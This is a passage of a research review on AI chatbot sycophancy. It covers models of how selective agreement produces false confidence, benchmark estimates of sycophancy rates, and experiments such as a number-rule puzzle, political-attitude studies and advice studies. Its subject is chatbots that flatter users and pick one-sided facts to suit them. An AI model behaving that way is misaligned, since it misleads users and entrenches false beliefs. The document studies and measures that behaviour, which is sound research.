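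Ghosh and colleagues chose these numbers to show what the equation can do, and did not estimate them from data on users. To keep the mathematics manageable, they also assume that the chatbot's influence increases in proportion to the user's conviction, but a real chatbot may run out of stronger ways to agree. The model does not specify how much conversation one unit of time represents, so it cannot predict whether a spiral takes an afternoon or a year. By contrast, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of accumulating and fading influence to real conversations in *The Dynamics of Delusion*.

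The dynamical models show that a tipping point can arise without a Bayesian user. It needs only feedback that grows faster than the user's resistance while her belief is still moderate. The models don't show whether people's beliefs behave this way. If beliefs do, slightly more sycophancy could make a large difference to users near the threshold and hardly any to the rest.

A chatbot's sycophancy may also change with use. In Gallacher's extension, the chatbot responds to the user's satisfaction, and sycophancy can develop from their interaction.

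The tipping-point formula for the hallucinating sycophant shows why a change in π during the conversation could matter. At π = 0.1, even a user who is 90% sure of the false claim tends to drift back towards the truth. If her visible pleasure at agreement raises π to 0.5, the chatbot supports the claim 65% of the time and she drifts further towards it. A chatbot that would have passed a safety test at the start of the conversation could therefore produce a lasting delusion by the end. Informed users might be slow to notice the change, because the simulated ones assume that π is constant and would have learned to trust the chatbot while π was low.

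Some indirect evidence supports this kind of change. Pulipaka and colleagues found that nearly all sycophantic failures in their tests came after the first reply, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when the model had a short profile of the user. But neither result shows that satisfaction causes the increase. The simulated user in the first study kept up the pressure throughout, which could explain the later failures even if the model did not adapt to what she enjoyed.

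If satisfaction does raise sycophancy, an experimenter can no longer assign each user a fixed π, because the user's own satisfaction partly determines it. The treatment then has to be the rule by which the chatbot adapts to satisfaction, and the natural comparison is a chatbot that adapts less strongly or not at all.

### How sycophantic are real chatbots?

Chandra and colleagues offer 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate of π in leading models. They take this range from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on mathematics problems and medical questions. After the model answered, the researchers presented a rebuttal and counted any change of answer as sycophancy.

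The models changed their answers in 58.19% of all cases, from wrong to right in 43.52% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. Three quarters of the changes that the benchmark counts as sycophancy were therefore corrections. Some of these may still have been sycophantic, since a model that changes its answer after every objection will also do so when the objection is sound. But the benchmark would also count the changes of a model that changes its answer only when the objection is sound. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same benchmark but counts only changes from right to wrong, because the opposite change is not clearly an error.

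The 14.66% is a share of all cases, including those in which the first answer was already wrong and so could not change from right to wrong. It therefore does not estimate π either. At least 43.52% of cases began with a wrong answer, so at most 56.48% began with a right one. In those cases, the models abandoned the right answer at least 26% of the time (14.66 ÷ 56.48).

The choice of figure changes what the model predicts:

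| Value used for π | Tipping point with the hallucinating sycophant | Does a false belief sustain itself with the factual sycophant (two facts)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | None | No |
| 0.26 | 78% | No |
| 0.5 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 54% | Yes |

Real chatbots would be well inside the dangerous range at 50% to 70%, even if they never said anything false, but at 15% sycophancy would only slow users' return to the truth.

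Another problem is that the rebuttals could include arguments and citations, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to the argument and not to the person who made it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi partly separated the two by varying how the model encountered a counterargument. Models were more likely to endorse it when the user raised it as a follow-up than when both arguments appeared together for evaluation, so the conversational setting itself produces some of the agreement. The replays by Huang and Zhang showed that models also change their answers without any objection, and a count of all changes includes those too.

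Batista and Griffiths cite another study, by Wang and colleagues, that comes closer to the set-up in Chandra and colleagues' model because the user simply states an opinion. Seven families of language models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. This rate is higher than the corresponding π, because even an impartial chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model supports the false claim 40% of the time. With that baseline, 63.7% agreement would correspond to a π of about 0.4. The right correction for real language models depends on how often they would make the same mistakes without hearing the user's opinion.

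In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) account for the possibility that a user's opinion is legitimate evidence. They asked models to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as the result of a negotiation, when no one had given an opinion, when a named third party had predicted the outcome, and when the user had predicted it. A model that treats opinions only as information should shift its estimate about equally for both people. Any extra shift towards the user's view suggests sycophancy.

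Atwell and colleagues measured this movement in log odds, so that shifts from different starting probabilities are comparable. When they asked each model once for a probability, the user's opinion shifted GPT-4o mini's estimate by 0.398, but a third party's opinion shifted it by 0.323. Only the difference of 0.075 was specific to the user, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 52%. Without the third-party comparison, the test would have overstated GPT-4o mini's sycophancy about fivefold. The user-specific shift was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.069, but for the smallest version of Llama 3.2 it was 1.163, enough to raise 50% to 76%. But Atwell and colleagues expected that mentioning only one person's opinion would already hint at what the user thought, so subtracting the third-party shift may remove some of the sycophancy too.

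They use their second measure to test whether sycophancy makes the model reason less consistently. They ask the model how likely the outcome is before any evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these answers they calculate the probability that Bayes' rule requires, and compare it with the one the model states. The model's probabilities do not have to be accurate, so the method also works for moral questions with no agreed answer.

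A model can be quite sycophantic even if its Bayesian error barely changes, because the same shift toward the user's opinion can raise the error in some cases and lower it in others. Suppose a model's own estimates imply 60% but it states 65%. If the user's opinion moves it to 72%, its error grows from 5 points to 12. If it had instead started at 55% and moved to 62%, its error would have fallen from 5 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns in Claude Haiku 4.5. The user's opinion increased the typical error by 3.2 percentage points where the model had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it by 9.1 where the model had underreacted. Overall, the error barely changed. The calculation also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that gives it reasonable weight could appear inconsistent.

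Neither measure can be converted directly into π. Both are based on the probability a model states when asked, whereas π describes how often it chooses its reply to suit the user. A model could assign a claim a probability of 50%, keep to that figure when asked, and still mention only the facts that support the user's view.

The definition of π suggests a more direct test. Ask a chatbot the same question many times, sometimes as a user who believes a claim and sometimes as one who believes the opposite, and record how often its replies support the claim. Let s be how often an impartial chatbot would support it. For a chatbot that can invent evidence,

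support when the user believes the claim = s(1 − π) + π

support when the user believes the opposite = s(1 − π)

The difference between the two is π. The difference is zero for an impartial chatbot, and also for one that hallucinates at random or always errs in the same direction. But a truthful chatbot cannot always find a fact that suits the user, because sometimes all the relevant facts point the same way. With two facts to choose from, the difference is only 0.48π, so a difference of 0.3 would mean a π of about 0.63. To estimate π for a truthful chatbot, researchers would therefore also need to know how many relevant facts it could have mentioned.

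*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a related design. Models first judged an opinion or action as if it belonged to an unspecified other person, and then replied to a user who described it as their own. The paper measures sycophancy by the change in verdict, and uses five wordings of each request to reduce the influence of phrasing. If the first judgment is impartial, this change understates π, because the verdict stays the same when the chatbot would have supported the user anyway. For a claim that an impartial chatbot supports 40% of the time, the difference would be 0.6π.

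The test also has to count agreement that gives the user evidence, rather than praise. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in the logs it studied attributed grand significance to the user. That figure measures praise, and only evidence affects belief in the model by Chandra and colleagues. For the same reason, the opinions in the test should not contain arguments, or the control condition should contain the same arguments from someone else.

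Even a well-measured π for one type of question may not apply to others. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, a benchmark that tests separately whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute, mirrors the user's views, favours ideas attributed to the user and goes along with delusions. Models' scores on these tests correlated only weakly (below 0.3), perhaps because the tests have measurement problems or because sycophancy consists of several tendencies. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested newer models and found the lowest sycophancy scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and moderate to high ones for Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

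An average across conversations can hide this variation. Suppose a hallucinating chatbot is fully sycophantic in one conversation out of ten and impartial in the other nine. Its average π is 0.1, the same as for a chatbot whose π is 0.1 in every conversation. But it would cause catastrophic spirals in about 5.6% of 100-round conversations that start at even odds, compared with about 3% for the other chatbot. Estimating the danger therefore requires the distribution of π across conversations, including long ones with users who are already nearly convinced.

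## Experiments that separate selected facts from praise and falsehood

In the models, users become falsely confident because they mistake selected facts for a fair sample. To test whether people make the same mistake, an experimenter must show them selected facts without the false statements and praise that tend to accompany such facts in real conversations. Batista and Griffiths came close to this with a number puzzle in which a chatbot could mislead people using only true examples.

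### A puzzle with only true examples

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the puzzle in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule, which they had to find by proposing other sets of three numbers. Most people proposed sets that fitted their own guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" might try 8-10-12, learn that it obeyed the rule and feel more certain. But the rule was only that the numbers increase, so every set that fitted this guess would obey it. Only a set that did not fit the guess, such as 1-2-3, could have exposed the mistake.

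Testing a guess on cases that fit it is often sensible. But when the guess is narrower than the truth, such tests can't show that it is wrong, because every case that fits the guess also fits the truth.

In the version by Batista and Griffiths, the chatbot supplied the sets, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. Each of the 557 participants saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then gave two more sets, one at a time, and the participant guessed and rated again after each. Any change in confidence therefore came from just those two sets. The median participant finished the session in 5.4 minutes.

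Each participant met one of five versions of the chatbot:

| Version | How it chose the next set | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a list of random even numbers prepared in advance | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | As it liked, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% | No more than +9.5 points |
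| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | As it liked, with no instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The random version is an impartial chatbot because its examples do not depend on the participant's guess. The confirming version is a factual sycophant. It misled people with true evidence, since its instructions required every example to obey the true rule.

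A true example can strongly mislead a participant who doesn't realise it was chosen to fit her guess. Suppose she guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. The even numbers from 2 to 100 make 125,000 ordered sets of three (50 × 50 × 50), and only 48 of these go up in steps of two. If she thinks the chatbot picks at random from all the sets that obey the rule, a set of this kind is certain to appear if her guess is right, but has only a 48 in 125,000 chance if any even numbers will do. The likelihood ratio is about 2,600 in favour of her guess. If the chatbot instead picked the set to fit her guess, she would have seen one like it under either rule, and the ratio is 1.

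Confidence collapsed with random examples because they almost always refuted the guess immediately. A random set of even numbers almost never goes up in twos.

The difference between the confirming and random versions approximates the controlled direct effect of sycophancy with falsehood held at zero. By the end, the change in confidence was 66 points higher with confirming examples. Only 9.5 of those points came from a rise in the confirming group's confidence. The other 56.8 were doubt that participants would have developed with an impartial chatbot. Comparing only the confirming group's confidence before and after the conversation would have shown about a seventh of the effect.

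The disconfirming version would have been a poor substitute for the random one. It lowered confidence much less, and fewer of its users found the rule, probably because its sets contradicted the participant's guess but still fit similar guesses. For someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two, Batista and Griffiths give the example 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps and so suggests another wrong rule. A random set such as 48-6-30 would rule out both guesses. Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one can overstate the effect of sycophancy, but here it would have understated the effect on confidence by more than half.

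The agreeable version, which Batista and Griffiths instructed to make participants feel intelligent and correct, provides a rough test of praise. It raised confidence no more than the confirming examples did. Twice as many participants found the rule with it as with the default chatbot, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups of about 100. Praise therefore did no visible harm beyond that of the default chatbot. But the agreeable version also chose its own examples, so the experiment does not separate the effect of praise from that of selection.

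### How firm the puzzle results are

The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones. Fewer did, but the difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 14.5-point disadvantage to a 2.9-point advantage for confirming examples. People using the default chatbot found the rule significantly less often than those using the disconfirming one, but only in a one-sided test. The large gap in discovery rates between the default and random versions came from an exploratory analysis.

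By contrast, the predicted difference in confidence between confirming and disconfirming examples was clear, at 30 points. It also appeared among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring false confidence directly, since all of these people ended with a wrong answer. Looking only at people who failed could distort the comparison, because the chatbot affected who failed, but more than 85% of each group failed.

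Participants rated their confidence in whatever rule they had in mind at the time, so someone who abandoned a confident wrong guess for a hesitant right one would count as having lost confidence. The 56.8-point fall in the random group therefore reflects both the rejection of old guesses and uncertainty about new ones.

Dropout also differed between the groups, but it was too small to explain the main differences. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of participants in the random group and 1.8% in the confirming group. Even if everyone in the random group with a missing rating had gained 9.5 points, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 46 points. The random group's discovery rate would be inflated if random examples drove away the most confused people. But even if all 53 people in the experiment who gave no final guess had been in the random group,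 and none of them would have found the rule, about 15% of that group would still have found it, assuming groups of equal size. That is more than twice the default chatbot's rate.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaves like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. The two versions passed a test of equivalence, but they could have differed considerably and still passed. The margin for discovery was 11.9 percentage points either way, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate, and the margin for confidence was 11.3 points, twice the default chatbot's effect. Similar results also don't prove that the default chatbot chose its examples in the same way, since it could have raised confidence through praise or encouragement.

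The size of the effect depends on the puzzle. One counterexample refutes a guess about a number rule, but a single alarming headline does not settle whether vaccines are safe. An impartial chatbot can therefore correct a wrong belief much faster in the puzzle than in most real conversations, so withholding the correction has a bigger effect in the puzzle. Participants also had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths think the effect on political and social beliefs could be smaller, because people hold them more firmly, or larger, because developers take particular care to stop models from causing offence on such subjects.

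The experiment did not include a chatbot that lied, but researchers could use the same puzzle to test one. If a participant guessed "numbers going up by two", a hallucinating sycophant could falsely claim that 3-5-7 obeys the rule, while a random hallucinator would make false claims about sets unrelated to the guess. With the confirming and random versions, these would make up the four chatbots needed to separate the effects of sycophancy from those of falsehood.

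### One-sided facts and praise in political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied beliefs that people care about more. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, who talked briefly to a chatbot about a divisive political issue. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes how they set up each one:

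| Participants | Topics | Models | Versions of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Validating, challenging, no special instructions, unrelated chat |
| 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | The same four |
| 1,183 | Political issues | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Validating or challenging, each with or without facts, and unrelated chat |

In the unrelated chat, people talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. They heard nothing about the issue, so this condition is closer to having no chatbot than to having an impartial one.

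Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme, meaning further from the middle of the scale, by 2.68 percentage points and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The chatbot that challenged them reduced both, with extremity falling by 2.28 points. Nearly half of the difference in extremity between the two chatbots therefore came from the challenging one making people more moderate.

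These effects are small compared with the changes in the number puzzle, as one would expect. People come to a conversation about gun control with years of opinions and information, and no single fact can prove them wrong.

An ordinary chatbot can be harmful in one task and mildly useful in another. In the number puzzle, the default version of GPT-5.1 did about as much harm as the confirming one. But GPT-4o with no special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, though Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. These experiments differed in both model and task. A chatbot running a guessing game has to produce an example that responds to the player's guess, whereas a chatbot discussing gun control can easily mention arguments on both sides. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the standard chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings.

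The third experiment separated facts from praise by having some participants talk to a validating or challenging chatbot that supplied facts, and others to one that only validated or challenged them. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating version ended with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the challenging version. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

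This is direct evidence against the idea that praise alone entrenches political views, though it leaves some room for doubt. The difference was significant with facts and not significant without them, but the two differences might still be similar in size, so the results do not establish that facts were responsible. The comparison is also between agreement and disagreement, so it cannot separate how much supportive facts entrenched people from how much contrary facts moderated them.

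The chatbots may also have presented hallucinations as facts, so the experiment separates evidence from praise better than it separates true evidence from false. As with other policy questions, a rise in certainty about gun control is not necessarily false confidence. The number puzzle avoids both problems because its rule is known and the confirming examples obeyed it. The two studies complement each other because the puzzle provides cleaner evidence and the gun control experiment tests beliefs that people hold in everyday life.

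In a later experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied information and tone independently. Participants received search results about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. The information favoured or opposed the system, and the tone was either neutral or highly flattering. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes. Flattery had a smaller but significant effect that did not depend on the information.

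The slant did not depend on what participants thought, so it was not sycophantic. But the result shows that slanted evidence can move attitudes more than a flattering tone does, and that tone can also do harm. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. That fits the calculations in which independent evidence slows or stops a spiral, although people who know about a subject may differ from others in other ways.

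### Removing the facts from conversations that correct beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. This is the reverse of sycophancy, but it raises the same question of whether the evidence or the pleasant manner changes people's minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated this by removing one feature of such conversations at a time. Its two experiments included 2,193 Americans who had named a conspiracy theory they found credible. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot, and the analysis included only those who started at 50 or above.

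In the first experiment, 1,290 people talked to a version of GPT-4 that argued against their theory. The table leaves out two variations of the experiment that changed only how the researchers measured belief. Neither made a detectable difference.

| Version of the conversation | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Inform only | The chatbot had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
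| Concise | The chatbot wrote about half as many words | 13.8 points |
| Debate | Participants thought of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Declared aim | Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| No facts | The chatbot tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without facts was clearly less effective than the standard one, with a fall in belief about two thirds smaller. Among people whose belief started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 after a standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after one without facts.

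To check what the instructions had changed, Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the chatbot's first message for its use of persuasive strategies. The inform-only version offered much less rapport than the standard one, by 1.42 standard deviations, but about as much evidence, and it was just as effective. The version without facts offered as much rapport as the standard one but far less evidence, by 1.90 standard deviations. It lost most of its effect, so effectiveness varied with evidence rather than rapport.

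In the version without facts, the chatbot still said that the theory was false. It then used stories and analogies, and often asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made only 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Differences between individual conversations support the same conclusion. Belief fell by 4.9 points more for each additional standard deviation of facts and evidence in the chatbot's first message. The additional drop was 3.2 points for citing sources and experts, and almost exactly zero for rapport. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the first message responded to the theory the participant had described, and some theories may be both easier to rebut with evidence and easier to give up.

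The second experiment tested whether a dialogue was necessary. It used GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, some of whom received a single message tailored to their theory. Belief fell by 11.8 points after this message, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat on an unrelated subject. After adjustment for initial belief, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%. Rapport has little time to develop in a single message. The small fall after an unrelated chat suggests that part of the 3.8-point fall without facts in the first experiment would have happened anyway.

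Rapport could still have a modest effect. In the first experiment, each comparison with the standard version could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues also never tested an unusually warm chatbot, so they cannot say what effect one would have.

The instruction to avoid facts is another bundled treatment, because it also removed sources, precision and reasoning. A chatbot that reasoned well without citing facts might have kept more of the effect. But all four are part of an argument's content, so the main contrast between content and rapport still holds.

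Applying the result to sycophancy requires more caution. A chatbot can't validate a belief while correcting it, even if its tone is warm. The experiment shows that warmth adds little to a correction, but praise for a false belief might work differently. Such praise would still have to affect belief without offering evidence, and the version without facts shows that a chatbot has difficulty doing this even in a conversation meant to persuade.

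Trust in AI made a modest difference. Across three experiments, two of them from earlier work, each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale increased the effect of the conversation by about 2 points. But even among people with low trust, the conversations reduced belief by about 11 points more than an unrelated chat did. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, people with more prior trust in AI were less affected by slanted information, while those who tended to see machines as reliable judges were more affected. General trust in AI may therefore be a poor measure of the naive user's more specific mistake.

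### How praise could still matter

Selective evidence is the best-supported path from sycophancy to false confidence. The number puzzle gives the strongest support because it compared true examples chosen to suit the user with true examples chosen at random. The political experiments suggest that selective evidence also affects beliefs people already hold, though the effects are much smaller. False statements can add to false confidence, as they did when a chatbot promoted conspiracy theories. But that chatbot was not sycophantic, so the result does not show how much more harm a sycophantic chatbot does by inventing facts.

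Praise appears to have little direct effect on people's beliefs about the topic, but it may affect how they see themselves. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. People who think more highly of their own judgement might then give less weight to those who disagree, but the experiments did not follow participants long enough to test this.

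Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, which is close to the naive user's mistake. People may therefore discount contrary evidence from a chatbot that challenges them while accepting one-sided evidence from one that agrees.

Praise could also expose people to more selected evidence by keeping them in the conversation, even if it never changes a belief directly. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a naive user might be 92% sure of a false claim while talking to a chatbot that selects from five true facts half the time. At the average rate at which her belief drifts, she would need about 20 more rounds to pass 99%, and praise could persuade her to keep talking that long.

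## Experiments on advice: sycophantic chatbots against other advice and none

Two large experiments on chatbot advice seem to contradict each other, in large part because they used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one and found that the sycophantic one made people more convinced that they had been right in a dispute. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot and found that the chatbot moved people away from the choice they were leaning towards, even though it was measurably sycophantic.

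### Disputes with other people

The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 includes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's responses had supported the poster. Participants did not know the forum's verdict. Each read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum.

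In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues explain that they asked for conflicts that were ambiguous, so that people's beliefs could change, and low-stakes, to avoid distressing anyone.

The table shows the difference between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval, on seven-point scales.

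| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in people's messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

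The effect persisted when the reply's tone or apparent author changed. In the first experiment, some replies were warm and humanlike and others were neutral and machine-like, but tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it more highly than those who believed it came from an AI, but the apparent author didn't significantly change the effect of endorsement.

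Endorsement therefore seems to influence people through its verdict rather than its friendliness. If people regard a chatbot as impartial, its statement that they did nothing wrong can serve as evidence, even if it gives them no new facts. In the second experiment, the effect was larger among participants who considered the adviser more objective. But they rated its objectivity after reading the reply, so being persuaded may have made it seem more objective. The endorsing replies were also less likely to consider the other person's perspective, so they differed in the considerations they raised as well as in their verdict.

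The imagined disputes come closer to measuring false confidence than the live chats about real ones, because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. That judgement reflects the norms of one online community, but it is an independent standard. The live chats had no such standard for who had been right. Some of the 800 participants had presumably behaved well, and a disapproving chatbot might have made them doubt themselves for no good reason.

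The sycophantic chatbot in the live chats was realistic, since it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The comparison chatbot was less realistic because it always disapproved, which is far from what users normally encounter. When Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Some of the 1.04-point difference may also come from the comparison chatbot's disapproval rather than the sycophantic chatbot's endorsement.

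Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Someone who describes their own behaviour and gets practical suggestions without any objection may reasonably take the reply as a sign that they did nothing wrong.

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them less willing to take that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that some of the effect in the live chats came from the disapproving chatbot.

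### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks that economists and other social scientists often study. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In most of the 30 tasks, the choice affected how much participants earned.

For each decision, participants first reported which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or had no conversation, in random order. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus a sentence that told it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Conversations used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and lasted three minutes on average. The suggested opening message stated the participant's leaning, and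 86% of conversations began with that message unedited.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers compiled a list of 201 arguments for or against the options in the 30 tasks. They then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to identify which of these arguments the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

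The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The difference between the two chatbots' effects was clear, however.

One conversation shows how a mostly agreeable chatbot can talk someone out of their initial leaning. A participant had to decide how many tedious counting jobs to do at 25 cents each, and was leaning towards many. The ordinary chatbot was friendly throughout and raised several points in favour. But it also calculated that 20 jobs would pay $5 for perhaps 20 to 40 minutes of work, and warned that such tasks can feel longer than expected, and the participant committed to ten.

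The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was statistically significant in only ten, even at the lenient 10% level. Three tasks offered only two choices, so random changes of mind could have narrowed the gap. If nearly everyone in a group has chosen the same option, such changes will mostly move that group closer to the other group. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' certainty about each option, the overall narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.14 but remained significant.

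The more sycophantic chatbot had a small effect on average, but the effect also differed greatly between models. With GPT-4o, the extra instruction made little difference, as the ordinary version narrowed the gap by 0.17 and the more sycophantic one by 0.12. With GPT-5.2, the ordinary version narrowed the gap by 0.26, while the more sycophantic one widened it by a statistically insignificant 0.05. Most of the measured harm from extra sycophancy therefore came from the newer model, perhaps because it followed the instruction more closely.

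Most experts expected the opposite result for the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict how a sycophantic chatbot would affect choices in these tasks. 82.3% predicted that it would push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only 2.4% correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring people closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this.

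The experiment did not include an impartial chatbot, but its results allow a rough estimate of the effect one would have had. Raising the share of supportive arguments from 62% to 77% reduced the narrowing by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 0.012 per percentage point. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments on both sides would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations. Sycophancy would then have made the ordinary chatbot's effect about 40% smaller than an impartial one's, though its advice still narrowed the gap. By the same calculation, a chatbot would leave people further apart than no advice would if more than about 80% of its arguments were supportive. Both estimates are tentative because the experiment did not test shares as low as 50% or as high as 80%.

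The same shares of arguments give a rough estimate of π, the sycophancy rate in the simulations. If a chatbot supports a view in 62% of its arguments to people who hold it and in 38% to people who hold the opposite view, π is about 0.24, the difference between the two shares. For the deliberately sycophantic chatbot, π would be about 0.55, so the 50% to 70% range that Chandra and colleagues proposed for leading models fits that chatbot better than the ordinary one. At a π of 0.24, a naive user in their model would drift towards a false claim only if she were already more than about 82% sure of it.

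### Certainty without accuracy

A change in choices does not show whether people became overconfident, so Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how certain they were that the best decision was close to the one they had made. In seven tasks, they could compare the decision with a correct answer. The table shows changes relative to no chatbot, in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

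| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Clear difference between the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 | No (p = 0.09) |
| Certainty in the same tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 | No (p = 0.54) |
| Certainty in all other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and reduced error less than the ordinary one, as one would expect if sycophancy caused false confidence. In tasks with a correct answer, it made people more certain without making them detectably more accurate. But this result is sensitive to the adjustment, without which the more sycophantic chatbot reduced error by 0.10, almost as much as the ordinary one. The two chatbots' effects on certainty clearly differed only in tasks without a correct answer, where no one can tell how certain people should be.

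The figures for error and certainty also use different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure overconfidence. Participants may have been too unsure of themselves before the conversation, in which case some extra certainty would have been justified.

Another result gives stronger evidence that sycophancy affected beliefs. Participants also reported how confident they were that the best decision lay on one side of a fixed threshold, such as sending more than $1.50. Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings differed by 0.80 standard deviations on this measure. The more sycophantic chatbot increased the difference by 0.12, while the ordinary one reduced it by 0.07 or less. Compared with no advice, the more sycophantic chatbot therefore made people more confident in the direction they already leaned, but it had no detectable effect on their choices.

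A study that recorded only choices would have missed this increase in confidence. People can become surer of a view without acting differently, particularly when they make the decision a few minutes later and have already settled on a moderate answer. Their extra confidence might still matter if they later had to defend the decision or respond to new evidence, but the experiment did not test this. Many of these leanings may also have been sensible, so greater confidence in them isn't necessarily false.

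### Why the two studies can both be right

Both studies found that more agreement pushes people towards their initial view. But in the 30 tasks, compared with no conversation, the chatbot's information moved people away from that view, and it affected their choices more than the agreement did.

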